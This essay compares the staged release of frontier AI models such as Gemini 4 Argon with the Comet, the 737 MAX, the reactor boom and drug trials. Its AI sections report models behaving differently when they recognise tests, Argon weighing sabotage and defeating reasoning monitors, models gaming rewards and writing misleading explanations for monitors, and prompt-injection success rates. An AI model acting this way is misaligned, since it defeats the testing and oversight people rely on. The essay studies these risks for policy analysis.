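Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first gave it mainly to members of its Fairwind Program, a group of governments and trusted partners that work on cyber defence. In BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, says that abilities at this level require "a phased approach". Google planned to use the testers' feedback to strengthen its safeguards, but gave no date for a wider release. Early tests had already found a serious flaw that earlier frontier models had missed in software that hospitals around the world use.

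The wider release came 13 days later, when Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Free users of Gemini still had to wait (Digital Trends, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*), but a subscription at $20 a month was enough (Engadget, *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*), a price that criminals can also afford.

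Google strengthened the safeguards at the same time. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes three layers of protection against users who try to trick the model. Software first examines each request in the context of the conversation. Components inside the model then check for dangerous requests that seem harmless. A third layer tracks the model's reasoning and can end the conversation. Google also built a tool that monitors agents for signs that they are departing from their instructions.

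Thirteen days is long enough to collect complaints and tighten filters, but not for much else. If software makers need 30 days to get a repair to their customers, as in the earlier example, attackers would have had Argon for the last 17 of those days. The public would have had to rely on Google's refusals during that time.

About two weeks after Argon's wider release, Google announced a stronger successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that a select group of cybersecurity experts would get it first, then more of Fairwind's 650 partners, and soon developers, businesses and consumers. So Google had made limited release a regular part of its launches. But it had only those two weeks of public experience with Argon before it announced Carbon, which uses the same safeguards. That experience could have improved Carbon's filters, but it came too late to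 have much influence on how Google trained the model.

### Faults that a small trial can't find

Most of the important findings in these cases came from inside the companies. Internal tests revealed the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, Astra and Argon and the unauthorised behaviour of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI's staff were the first to sense that GPT-4o had changed. No developer in the six cases reported stopping a wider release because of what outside users encountered in a limited one. The evidence therefore supports testing before release more strongly than widening access in steps. Limited release has helped mainly by giving defenders time rather than by finding faults.

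Some faults matter only when a model is widely used. Punto Informatico reports that in Google's tests Argon obeyed instructions hidden in web pages, code or emails only 0.7% of the time. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but if every attempt has the same independent chance, an attacker who makes 100 has about an even chance that at least one works. Such an attacker might never appear in a trial with a few hundred careful partners, but many will target a model with millions of users.

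People's habits can also change after release. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that users had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier. Even a much larger trial at the launch of GPT-4o could have missed this, because most of those users hadn't yet started asking for such advice.

Vetted users seldom attempt misuse, and a criminal who wanted to use Argon could wait two weeks and subscribe. The absence of misuse during a limited release is therefore almost no evidence about what will happen after a wider one. Monitoring of GPT-2 had the same weakness, even though anyone could download the smaller versions.

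Staged testing can also miss faults in models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, oversteps its instructions in one task out of 50 when it takes the task to be real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised no tests, 100 tests would have an 87% chance of exposing the fault. If it recognised nine out of ten, only about ten of the 100 could reveal the fault, and the chance would fall to 18%. The developer would then need about 1,000 tests to restore the 87% chance. If Heron recognised every test, no number of tests would expose the fault.

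Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and on models doing badly on purpose. *Gemini 4 Argon*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, finds that Argon recognises tests much more often, but that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. In one case Argon decided against sabotage because, it wrote in its reasoning, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The decision was right, but this reason would not apply if Argon believed that nobody was studying it.

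Developers can also read a model's reasoning as it works, hoping to spot a bad plan before the model carries it out. According to thezvi, Argon can often defeat this monitoring when it has a motive to, but it then does worse on hard tasks. That is mildly reassuring, since the most dangerous plans are likely to be hard.

Test awareness is a reason to favour a limited release over more laboratory tests. Customers give the model real work, which it is less likely to treat as a test, and the developer can watch what it does. This helps only if the developer keeps good records and reviews them, and if the damage from a single failure would be bearable.

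Testing can itself be dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that in 2026, models under test harmed organisations outside the companies that built them.

### Models that may never come out

Some OpenAI and Anthropic employees doubt that their companies' strongest unreleased models are safe to release, for two main reasons, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which summarises a November 2026 report by Axios. The first is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, can lead advanced models to get around restrictions to earn the reward. The second is that models increasingly conceal their reasoning, and the most advanced ones reportedly write misleading explanations to satisfy the people who monitor them.

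If that is right, it weakens premise 2 more than any earlier case does. A developer can show that a model is able to write an attack program by getting it to write one, but it can't show in the same way that a model has no hidden tendency to disobey. To judge that, it depends heavily on the model's visible reasoning. One researcher, quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". A model that could do that would pass every stage, so passing would be very weak evidence that it was safe.

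Some employees thought the companies could solve the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Keeping such a model inside the company permanently would protect the public from misuse, but staff would keep using it without knowing whether they could trust it, and the gap between the company's internal models and those available to the public would grow.

The report calls for some caution because its more than two dozen sources were anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a journalist. Developers also leave some models unreleased without being frightened by them. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many of the company's own tasks and which it had no plans to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to sell (Axios' *Anthropic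 sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). OpenAI said in November that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. If those requirements depend on reading a model's reasoning, their reliability will depend on how honest that reasoning is.

| Case | Stage at which the problem appeared | Did staging help? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Partners' research between releases showed that people believed its fake news; OpenAI found little misuse at any stage | A little: OpenAI had time to build a detector, but others published a similar model before the last step |
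| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers sensed it before release; the problem became clear in general use | No: OpenAI overruled the testers, and the small trial measured whether users were pleased |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Internal tests | Probably: defenders had the model first, for about two months |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Internal tests | Partly: OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber functions, but the model remained harder to monitor |
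| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Internal tests | Yes: OpenAI held back the release |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | Internal and early tests | Somewhat: defenders had a short head start, and Google strengthened the safeguards |

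## Jet airliners and nuclear power plants

Frontier models are too new for anyone to know the long-term effects of their developers' haste. Companies that build aircraft and nuclear reactors have raced their rivals for much longer, and investigators have had decades to study what went wrong. Some companies rushed ahead despite a danger they already understood, and more care would have saved lives or money. Others met a danger that nobody was looking for, and extra time would have helped only if someone had thought of the right test.

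### The Comet

After the Second World War, the British company de Havilland decided to build a jet airliner, the Comet, instead of another propeller aircraft, hoping to get ahead of its rivals. The judge Lord Cohen led the official inquiry into the Comet's later crashes, and the inquiry's report, *Civil Aircraft Accident* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955), gives the schedule. Design work began in September 1946. The state airline BOAC agreed to buy the aircraft in January 1947, two and a half years before the first one flew. On 2 May 1952 the Comet became the first jet to carry passengers on a scheduled service.

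Several companies wanted to be first with a jet airliner, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's review *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. Avro Canada's Jetliner first flew two weeks after the Comet but never went into production. The Soviet Tu-104 didn't enter airline service until 1956, and Boeing's 707 followed in 1958. De Havilland could have spent another year on tests and still been first, although its managers couldn't have known that in 1952.

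Exactly a year after the first service, a Comet broke up in a storm near Calcutta and all 43 people on board died. An Indian court blamed the storm. On 10 January 1954 another Comet broke up in good weather near the island of Elba, killing 35. BOAC stopped its Comet flights the next day and resumed them on 23 March. Sixteen days later a third Comet fell into the sea near Naples, killing 21, and the government withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

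Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, then put a whole Comet cabin in a tank of water. An airliner's cabin holds air at a higher pressure than the air outside, so it swells slightly on every flight and shrinks on landing. The investigators imitated this by pumping water in and out. They used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb when it burst. The cabin had already made 1,230 flights and failed after the equivalent of 1,830 more. A crack had started at the corner of a window. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated loads slowly crack a part that could easily withstand any one of them.

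Fishermen later recovered a piece of the Elba aircraft's roof that showed metal fatigue beside another window. Searchers found too little of the Naples aircraft to prove the cause, but the inquiry thought the same explanation fitted.

### Whether more tests would have found the fault

De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin to twice its normal pressure, although the rules required only that a cabin show no permanent distortion at one and a third times normal pressure. Its engineers and the British regulator believed that a cabin that passed this test would not fail from fatigue. In the summer of 1953, with Comets already carrying passengers, de Havilland's engineers pressurised the front section of a cabin thousands of times to see how long it would last. It lasted far longer than the 10,000 flights they expected an aircraft to make.

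| Cabin | Times pressurised before failure |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section, 1953 | About 18,000 |
| Whole Comet in the water tank, 1954 | 3,060 |
| Comet lost near Elba | 1,290 |
| Comet lost near Naples | 900 |

The 1953 test was misleading because de Havilland reused the section that it had earlier taken to double pressure. That overload had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, so the metal carried less of the strain at normal pressure and took much longer to crack. De Havilland had accidentally made the test section more durable than the Comets that airlines flew, which had never been overloaded this way.

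More of the same testing would therefore have given more false reassurance, but a different test would probably have exposed the fault quickly. De Havilland applied about 16,000 cycles of pressure between July and September 1953. At that rate, an unused cabin as strong as the one in the water tank would have failed after less than three weeks of testing.

One cabin might have lasted unusually long by chance, since supposedly identical structures can have very different lifespans. According to evidence given to the inquiry, a ninefold range was normal for metal under such high stress. But if the Naples aircraft, at 900 flights, was the weakest Comet, that range would put the strongest at 8,100 flights. This is still fewer than the 10,000 de Havilland expected, which should have worried its engineers.

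The inquiry decided that de Havilland wasn't to blame, because it had followed what was then good engineering practice. But the tools to find the fault already existed. The company had calculated an average stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch around the window corners, less than half of what the metal could bear. Investigators later attached strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, and estimated a stress of about 43,000 at the window's edge, two-thirds of the metal's strength. De Havilland could have fitted the same gauges before 1952 but thought its strength tests were enough.

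Aircraft designers also knew about fatigue. Between 1949 and 1951 they had learned that gusts could wear out wings, and de Havilland tested the Comet's wings for this. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* recounts that when the inquiry opened, the government's lawyer cited Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway*, whose hero predicts that metal fatigue will bring down an airliner. But designers had missed that cabins might wear out sooner than wings. British officials first drafted a requirement for repeated pressure tests in October 1952, for military transport aircraft. They proposed one for airliners in June 1953, when the Comet had already been in service for a year.

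Competition influenced the Comet's design more than it caused any test to be skipped. To make a jet profitable, de Havilland had to fly it at about twice the usual height, where the cabin needed about 50% more pressure than was then common, and keep its structure as light as possible. The higher pressure and lighter structure brought the metal closer to its limits. There is no sign that anyone cancelled a fatigue test to save time.

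The return to service in March 1954 is much harder to excuse. A committee of BOAC, de Havilland and the regulator had spent the weeks after the Elba crash listing possible causes, of which it thought fire the most likely, and modifying the aircraft to deal with them. The government's safety advisers admitted that "no cause has yet been found", and that the Calcutta and Elba crashes might share one. They still saw no reason to restrict the Comet, since everyone had done all that seemed humanly possible.

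The water-tank test could have been done before the Comets flew again. The laboratory ordered it ten days after the Naples crash and had its answer by late June. If BOAC had asked for the test in January and kept the Comets grounded until it was finished, the 21 people who died near Naples would have lived. Nobody asked because de Havilland's engineers still thought the 1953 test had removed any doubt about the cabin. BOAC had a commercial interest in flying again, but the inquiry found no evidence that anyone had deliberately taken an unnecessary risk.

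### Whether being second helped Boeing

The Comet didn't return to airline service until 1958. On 4 October that year, BOAC used a new version, the Comet 4, to begin the first transatlantic jet passenger service. Pan American began flying the Boeing 707 across the Atlantic three weeks later. De Havilland was first again but still lost the market. It and its successor built 114 Comets in total, including prototypes, while Boeing built more than 800 707s.

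The Comet's four years on the ground certainly gave Boeing an opening, as well as time to use what everyone had learned about cabins from the accidents. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, later said that people from American manufacturers had privately told him the same thing would have happened to one of them if the Comet hadn't failed first. According to the FAA, Boeing designed the 707 to be "fail-safe", meaning that if one part cracked, others would carry its load and stop the crack from spreading. De Havilland had relied on estimating how long each part would last and replacing it in time, which works only if the estimate is right.

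Boeing had other advantages that had little to do with coming second. The 707 carried far more passengers than the Comet, which made each seat cheaper, and a large air force order for a related tanker aircraft helped Boeing pay for development. Boeing's board had approved a prototype in April 1952, before the Comet carried a paying passenger. Even without the crashes, airlines would probably have preferred the bigger aircraft by 1960. The race fits the cases in *Better Late Than Early* where the second firm earns more.

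Regulators learned as well, and in 1956 Britain began to require a repeated pressure test on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. The same year Walker (1956), the head of structures at the government laboratory, wrote in *Pressure‐cabin Fatigue* that the life of pressure cabins could matter more than people had generally thought.

### The 737 MAX

Half a century later, Boeing was trying to catch up with its European rival Airbus. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with engines that burned much less fuel. Airlines ordered it in large numbers. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in the summer of 2011 American Airlines, a loyal customer, decided to buy hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing then chose to put new engines on the 737, a design first certified in 1967, and called the new version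 the 737 MAX. The A320neo entered service in January 2016 and the 737 MAX in May 2017.

The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could keep pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

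This happened on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 another false reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of how Boeing and the regulator let this happen. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation and concluded that pressure to compete with the A320neo led Boeing to cut costs, protect its schedule and avoid slowing production, sometimes at the expense of safety.

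Airlines that already flew 737s would save a great deal on training if their pilots could move to the MAX after a short computer course, without time in a simulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training. It therefore had a strong reason to make the new aircraft seem as much like the old one as possible, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

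The FAA might have caught the problem, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. In 2016 one of these employees asked others at Boeing what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty data, the two things that later caused the crashes. The concern never reached the FAA, and Boeing didn't adequately change the design in response.

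One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing didn't pass on the result, and wasn't legally required to. American accident investigators found in 2019 that when Boeing tested how pilots would cope with a false activation, it also left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The pilots in the real emergencies had to work out what was happening amid several conflicting warnings.

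Boeing made matters worse in 2016 with late changes that extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far as in the original design. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the changes but that key certification engineers didn't.

Boeing and others dispute parts of this history. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee's staff took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, in 2022.

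Some commentators place more of the blame on the airlines. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the same aircraft had suffered the same fault the day before its crash. That crew landed safely after a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told them which switches to use, so the emergency was survivable. But the captain who died the next day had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and a design is bad if a crew needs an extra pilot to find the right response. American investigators later complained that Ethiopia's final report covered too little of its crew's performance, though they agreed that MCAS had played a part.

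Engineers already understood the kind of mistake Boeing made, unlike the one that caught out de Havilland. Designers had known for decades that a system able to push an aircraft into a dive shouldn't depend on one sensor, and the version of MCAS on Boeing's military tanker used two. Boeing could have found the weakness without years of further tests, but fixing it required managers to accept the cost of a second sensor, a fuller manual and perhaps some hours of simulator training. A longer schedule without those changes would not have made the aircraft safer.

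After the first crash, it would have helped to ground the MAX until its software was fixed. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. As with the Comet, people who didn't fully understand the first accident wrongly judged that their measures were enough, and a second crash followed.

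The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted, and didn't clear it to fly again until November 2020. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) puts Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars. Airbus gained the most, and in October 2025 its A320 family overtook the 737 as the most-delivered airliner in history. Boeing's fear of losing customers in 2011 was reasonable, because customers were leaving, but it was wrong to treat simulator training for pilots as a greater threat than a crash.

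### Reactors at a fixed price

In December 1963, the utility Jersey Central Power & Light agreed to buy a nuclear power station at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, from General Electric. Under the "turnkey" contract, General Electric would deliver a complete, working plant for a fixed price of under $70 million. Jersey Central published figures showing that the plant would make electricity more cheaply than coal. General Electric's main rival, Westinghouse, made similar offers, and by 1966 the two companies had sold about a dozen such plants.

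General Electric and Westinghouse set these low prices to win a market, before either knew what a large reactor would cost to build. Under a turnkey contract, the manufacturer paid for cost overruns, and later estimates put the two companies' combined losses on the turnkey plants at close to $1 billion. In *The Turnkey Era in Nuclear Power* (1980), the economists Burness, Montgomery and Quirk study these contracts as a way of sharing risk between manufacturers and regulated utilities. General Electric stopped offering them in 1966 and Westinghouse soon followed, so the risk of overruns moved to the utilities and, through regulated electricity prices, often to their customers.

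Orders rose after this, though a cautious buyer might have taken it as a warning that the manufacturers no longer trusted their own prices. Utilities ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967, far more than in all the turnkey years. Philip Sporn, who had run American Electric Power, one of the country's largest utilities, called it a bandwagon. He complained in 1967 that many utilities were buying after only vague analysis, often because they wanted to get started in the nuclear business.

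That is close to the definition of fear of missing out, and Sporn knew the buyers well. But he was one observer, and utilities also had ordinary reasons to buy. Demand for electricity was doubling about every ten years, and coal smoke was becoming a political problem. A utility manager could also expect little criticism for buying what every other utility was buying, as the theory of reputational herding predicts.

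Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian explain the wave of orders differently in *Light Water* (1978). They argue that manufacturers, utilities and government officials kept repeating one another's optimistic cost estimates until everyone took them for established facts. In their account, the industry confused what it expected reactors to cost with what it had learned from building them. A turnkey price made this mistake easy because it looked like evidence of cost, though it showed only what General Electric was willing to charge, and a company may sell below cost to establish itself in a market.

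Utilities needed evidence from building and running a large plant, but they ordered reactors without waiting for it. At the start of 1966, the biggest commercial reactor running in the United States produced less than 300 megawatts. That summer the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, ordered reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts each. Oyster Creek didn't begin commercial operation until December 1969. By then, utilities had relied on its example to order dozens of reactors, many of them much larger.

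Safety equipment was also tested late. In a large reactor, the fuel could melt if a pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, so designers relied on emergency systems to flood the core again. In 1970 and 1971, government engineers in Idaho tested this on a small model, and most of the emergency water flowed out without reaching the core. Experts disagreed about whether the model resembled a full-sized reactor closely enough for the result to apply. The regulator held long hearings and tightened its rules while many plants were already under construction.

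According to the US Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), nuclear plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice what their builders had estimated, and those begun in the next two years cost almost three times the estimates. These figures exclude inflation and the cost of borrowing. Utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 orders.

Haste explains only part of this, because new environmental laws, slow construction and weaker demand in the 1970s would also have hurt an industry that expanded more slowly. But some of the new rules were a response to the jump in reactor size, and the plants became more expensive partly because builders had to change them during construction. If utilities had bought a few large reactors and waited until about 1970 to order the rest, they would have made the same mistakes on far fewer plants. The harm was mainly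 financial. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, destroyed a reactor but released little radiation.

### Locked in to one design

General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel. Canada developed a heavy-water reactor, and Britain and France built gas-cooled reactors. Robin Cowan asks in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) why light water came to dominate the world market even though many engineers thought other designs were better.

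Cowan traces the dominance of light water reactors to the US Navy, which chose them for submarines in the early 1950s because the design suited a compact reactor, and which paid for much of the early development. When utilities began to want reactors, American companies already knew how to build this kind. They learned more from each sale, which made the next one easier to win. Makers of rival designs had no such experience, and by the time their reactors were ready, customers, suppliers and regulators had organised themselves around light water. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969. Economists call this technological lock-in, where an early lead makes a technology hard to displace, whether or not it is the best.

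The turnkey contracts strengthened the lead the Navy had created. They were expensive for the two manufacturers but succeeded as a bid for market share, because they helped to spread the manufacturers' design across the world. The market then shrank, and no American utility ordered a new reactor for decades after 1978.

It is harder to show that the world locked in the wrong design. The alternatives never had as much money or practice, so nobody knows how good they would have become. Britain's experience suggests that a different design would not have protected against haste. In 1965 Britain ordered a gas-cooled station at Dungeness with reactors many times larger than the only prototype. The station didn't produce electricity until 1983.

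### How far the comparison with AI holds

Aviation's great advantage is that governments can ground unsafe aircraft. In 1954 and again in 2019, they grounded every aircraft of a type within days of the second crash, because they knew who owned each one. A developer can withdraw an online service just as quickly, as OpenAI did with an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but no one can recall a model's weights once they are published.

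People who want governments to certify AI models as they certify aircraft also assume that the product stays the same afterwards. An airliner mostly does, whereas a developer may retrain a model, change its instructions or give it new tools every few weeks. The difference is smaller than it seems, since the 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on a 1960s design and Boeing made its MCAS flight-control software more powerful late in development. The plane's history suggests that regulators should worry most about changes that a company calls minor, especially if it would lose money by calling them anything else.

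De Havilland's test of the Comet was misleading because the test cabin differed, in a way nobody noticed, from those in the aircraft it sold. An AI developer may be misled in much the same way if it tests a model without the tools that customers will connect to it, or if the model detects the test and behaves better than usual.

Copies of a model are more alike than copies of an aircraft. Comets wore out at different times, so the first failure gave a warning while most of the fleet was still sound. Every copy of a model has the same parameters and so the same weaknesses. This makes a good test more valuable, because its result applies to every copy. But while the Comet's windows failed without anyone trying to break them, criminals deliberately look for ways to make a model fail, and someone who discovers how to defeat the safeguards on one copy can do it to all the others on the same day.

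American rules now let an airliner enter service before its fatigue test is finished, but no aircraft may make more than half the number of flights simulated so far on the test airframe. AI developers could copy this rule for faults that build up with use. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, has watched it work alone for 20 hours at a time without trouble. The developer could limit customers to ten hours at a time and raise the limit as its tests got longer. The limit would not stop Heron from helping someone with a virus, which might take only five minutes.

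The reactor boom is the better comparison for how quickly companies move from one generation to the next. Google followed Gemini 4 Argon with Carbon within weeks, much as utilities ordered 1,000-megawatt reactors before anyone had run a reactor half that size. But a utility in 1963 had to wait six years to see how Oyster Creek would turn out. An AI developer can watch millions of people use its latest model within a month, so it can learn about faults that appear in that time far sooner than the utilities could.

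## Medicines, vaccines and driverless cars

A company must usually test a new medicine on a few people before testing it on many, and it can't sell the medicine until a regulator accepts the results. The utilities that ordered 1,000-megawatt reactors didn't have to wait for results from smaller ones. The drug industry has used staged testing for longer and on a larger scale than any other industry, and economists have argued since the 1970s about how serious its drawbacks are.

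### How a drug trial works

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it sends the drug regulator, the FDA, its animal test results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the human trials. The FDA has 30 days to respond. The trials then run in phases, which the FDA's *Step 3* describes.

| Phase | Main question | People | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
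| 1 | How much can the body tolerate, and what are the immediate side effects? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | What are the side effects in patients, and are there signs that it works? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Does it help patients, and does it have less common side effects? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

At these rates, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. The company can stop testing a drug at any point. The FDA can also delay or stop a trial by imposing a "clinical hold". It can do this if volunteers face an unreasonable risk, the researchers aren't qualified, or the company has misled volunteers or said too little about the dangers. Holds are rare because the agency usually asks for changes to the plan instead. A company normally needs good results from two large controlled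 trials before it applies to sell the drug.

Even phase 3 trials miss rare harms, for the same reason that small trials of AI models do. Companies and regulators therefore keep studying medicines after approval, in phase 4.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented thalidomide in 1954 and sold it as a sedative with supposedly no side effects. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness. An American company, Richardson-Merrell, applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell it in the United States, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

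American drug law was much weaker then. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, explains that a company had to show only that its drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the agency, found the evidence for thalidomide inadequate and kept refusing to approve the drug, despite constant pressure from the company. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked it to severe birth defects. It had harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries.

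The United States had very few cases, although about 20,000 patients there took the drug. Richardson-Merrell had given 1,200 doctors more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets, and the doctors had no legal duty to tell their patients that the drug was experimental. Seidman counts ten deformed babies whose mothers took tablets supplied in the United States, while WETA gives a total of 17 American cases.

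Congress was already considering a drug bill that grew out of Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on overpriced medicines that didn't work. According to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, the near-disaster helped the bill pass in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, show the FDA their plans before testing it on people, and get the subjects' consent. They could no longer treat the agency's silence as permission. *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals* (Greene and Podolsky, 2012) traces today's phased trials to this law.

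The new tests might not have caught thalidomide. An article from the Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who think the tests would have missed it. Laboratories seldom used the strain of rodent that would have revealed the defects, and a typical trial might have included too few births. The article infers that the FDA would surely have approved thalidomide under the older, looser rules.

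The FDA didn't approve thalidomide, but its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, hadn't discovered that the drug caused birth defects. She only had to withhold approval until doctors abroad did, so American families benefited from what other countries learned through terrible harm. A delay without tests can therefore be valuable when other people are already using the product. An AI developer that waits may learn from a rival's release in the same way, but only about faults that the two models share, and only if the rival doesn't wait too.

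### The drugs that never arrived

The new law made medicines much more expensive to develop. Seidman gives the example of Parke-Davis, which sent the FDA a 27-page report on a drug in 1938 and about 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, on an anaesthetic in 1968.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure what patients had lost because of the 1962 drug law. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new drugs a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the growth in prescriptions and in spending on doctors to predict that about 41 a year would have appeared after 1962 without the law, and he attributed the whole difference to it.

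Losing 25 drugs a year would do little harm if none of them worked. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, they would have lost interest in new drugs as they gained experience with them, but demand hardly fell in the four years after a launch. He also checked the American Medical Association's evaluations, counting every doubtful drug as ineffective or poor value. Even so, only 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 fell into that group, compared with nine of 94 from 1964–70.

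Peltzman concluded that patients lost benefits worth $300–400 million a year, plus about $50 million from reduced price competition. They saved far less by not buying useless drugs. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on medicines each year.

He warned readers to treat these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. His method was also unsuitable for drugs that do exceptional harm or good, such as thalidomide or a cure for a deadly disease. Such extreme cases matter most to anyone applying his argument to AI. In other work he suggested that people would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of disasters like thalidomide to get major new drugs sooner. Seidman calls that analysis "necessarily highly speculative".

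### Replies to Peltzman

The FDA told a Senate committee in 1973 that companies were still introducing as many important drugs as before. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas reply in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that most academic lists of important drugs do show a decline. They make a better criticism of Peltzman, that he never allowed for other causes of the decline. Scientists might have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more careful whatever the law required. The economist Stanley Lebergott said the number of adventurous drugs would have fallen even if the FDA had done nothing.

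Grabowski and his co-authors therefore compared the United States with Britain, where regulation stayed looser until about 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered for a given amount of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States but only threefold in Britain. If everything that caused the British decline also affected American companies, as they assumed, tighter regulation multiplied the cost of each new American drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. So the law did reduce innovation, but it caused only part of the decline that Peltzman blamed on it.

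*The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process* disputes that an unregulated market would supply good information about drugs. Patients can't judge the quality of a trial, so a company that runs a cheap, poor one can undercut a company that runs a good one. A regulator that sets the same standard for every company removes that advantage. AI developers face a similar problem if customers can't tell which ones tested their models properly.

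The pharmacologist William Wardell based his case against the FDA on a comparison of the medicines that became available in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971. He found that the United States was well behind, which critics called the "drug lag". The FDA approved no new heart and circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because a single official who distrusted drug companies could block them. In 1973 the agency denied that Americans were missing anything valuable. A year later, according to Seidman, the head of its Bureau of Drugs admitted that some of the foreign medicines were potential improvements.

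One of those medicines was practolol, a British heart drug that suited some asthma patients better than the American alternative. Peltzman mentioned it when senators pressed him for examples. By 1975 British doctors had found that practolol could damage patients' eyes and scar the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. The FDA's slowness had protected Americans from it. But trials in the early 1980s showed that other drugs of the same type saved lives after heart attacks, so the delay also led to deaths.

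Seidman thinks politicians care more about the victims of a bad drug than about people who die because a good one wasn't available, since only the first group can testify. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said he couldn't find any congressional hearing about the agency's failure to approve a drug. A regulator of AI models would probably feel the same pressure to refuse approval. Managers at an AI company feel the opposite pressure, to release, because they can count the customers they lose by waiting but not the accidents they prevent.

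### AIDS and approval on early evidence

AIDS changed the politics of drug approval because patients knew which drugs they were waiting for, and they organised. The FDA had moved quickly on the first AIDS drug, AZT, approving it in March 1987, less than two years after the first patient took it. Researchers had stopped the main trial early because 19 patients on the placebo had died, compared with one on AZT. In October 1988 more than 1,000 protesters from the group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand the same urgency for other drugs, and access to those still in trials.

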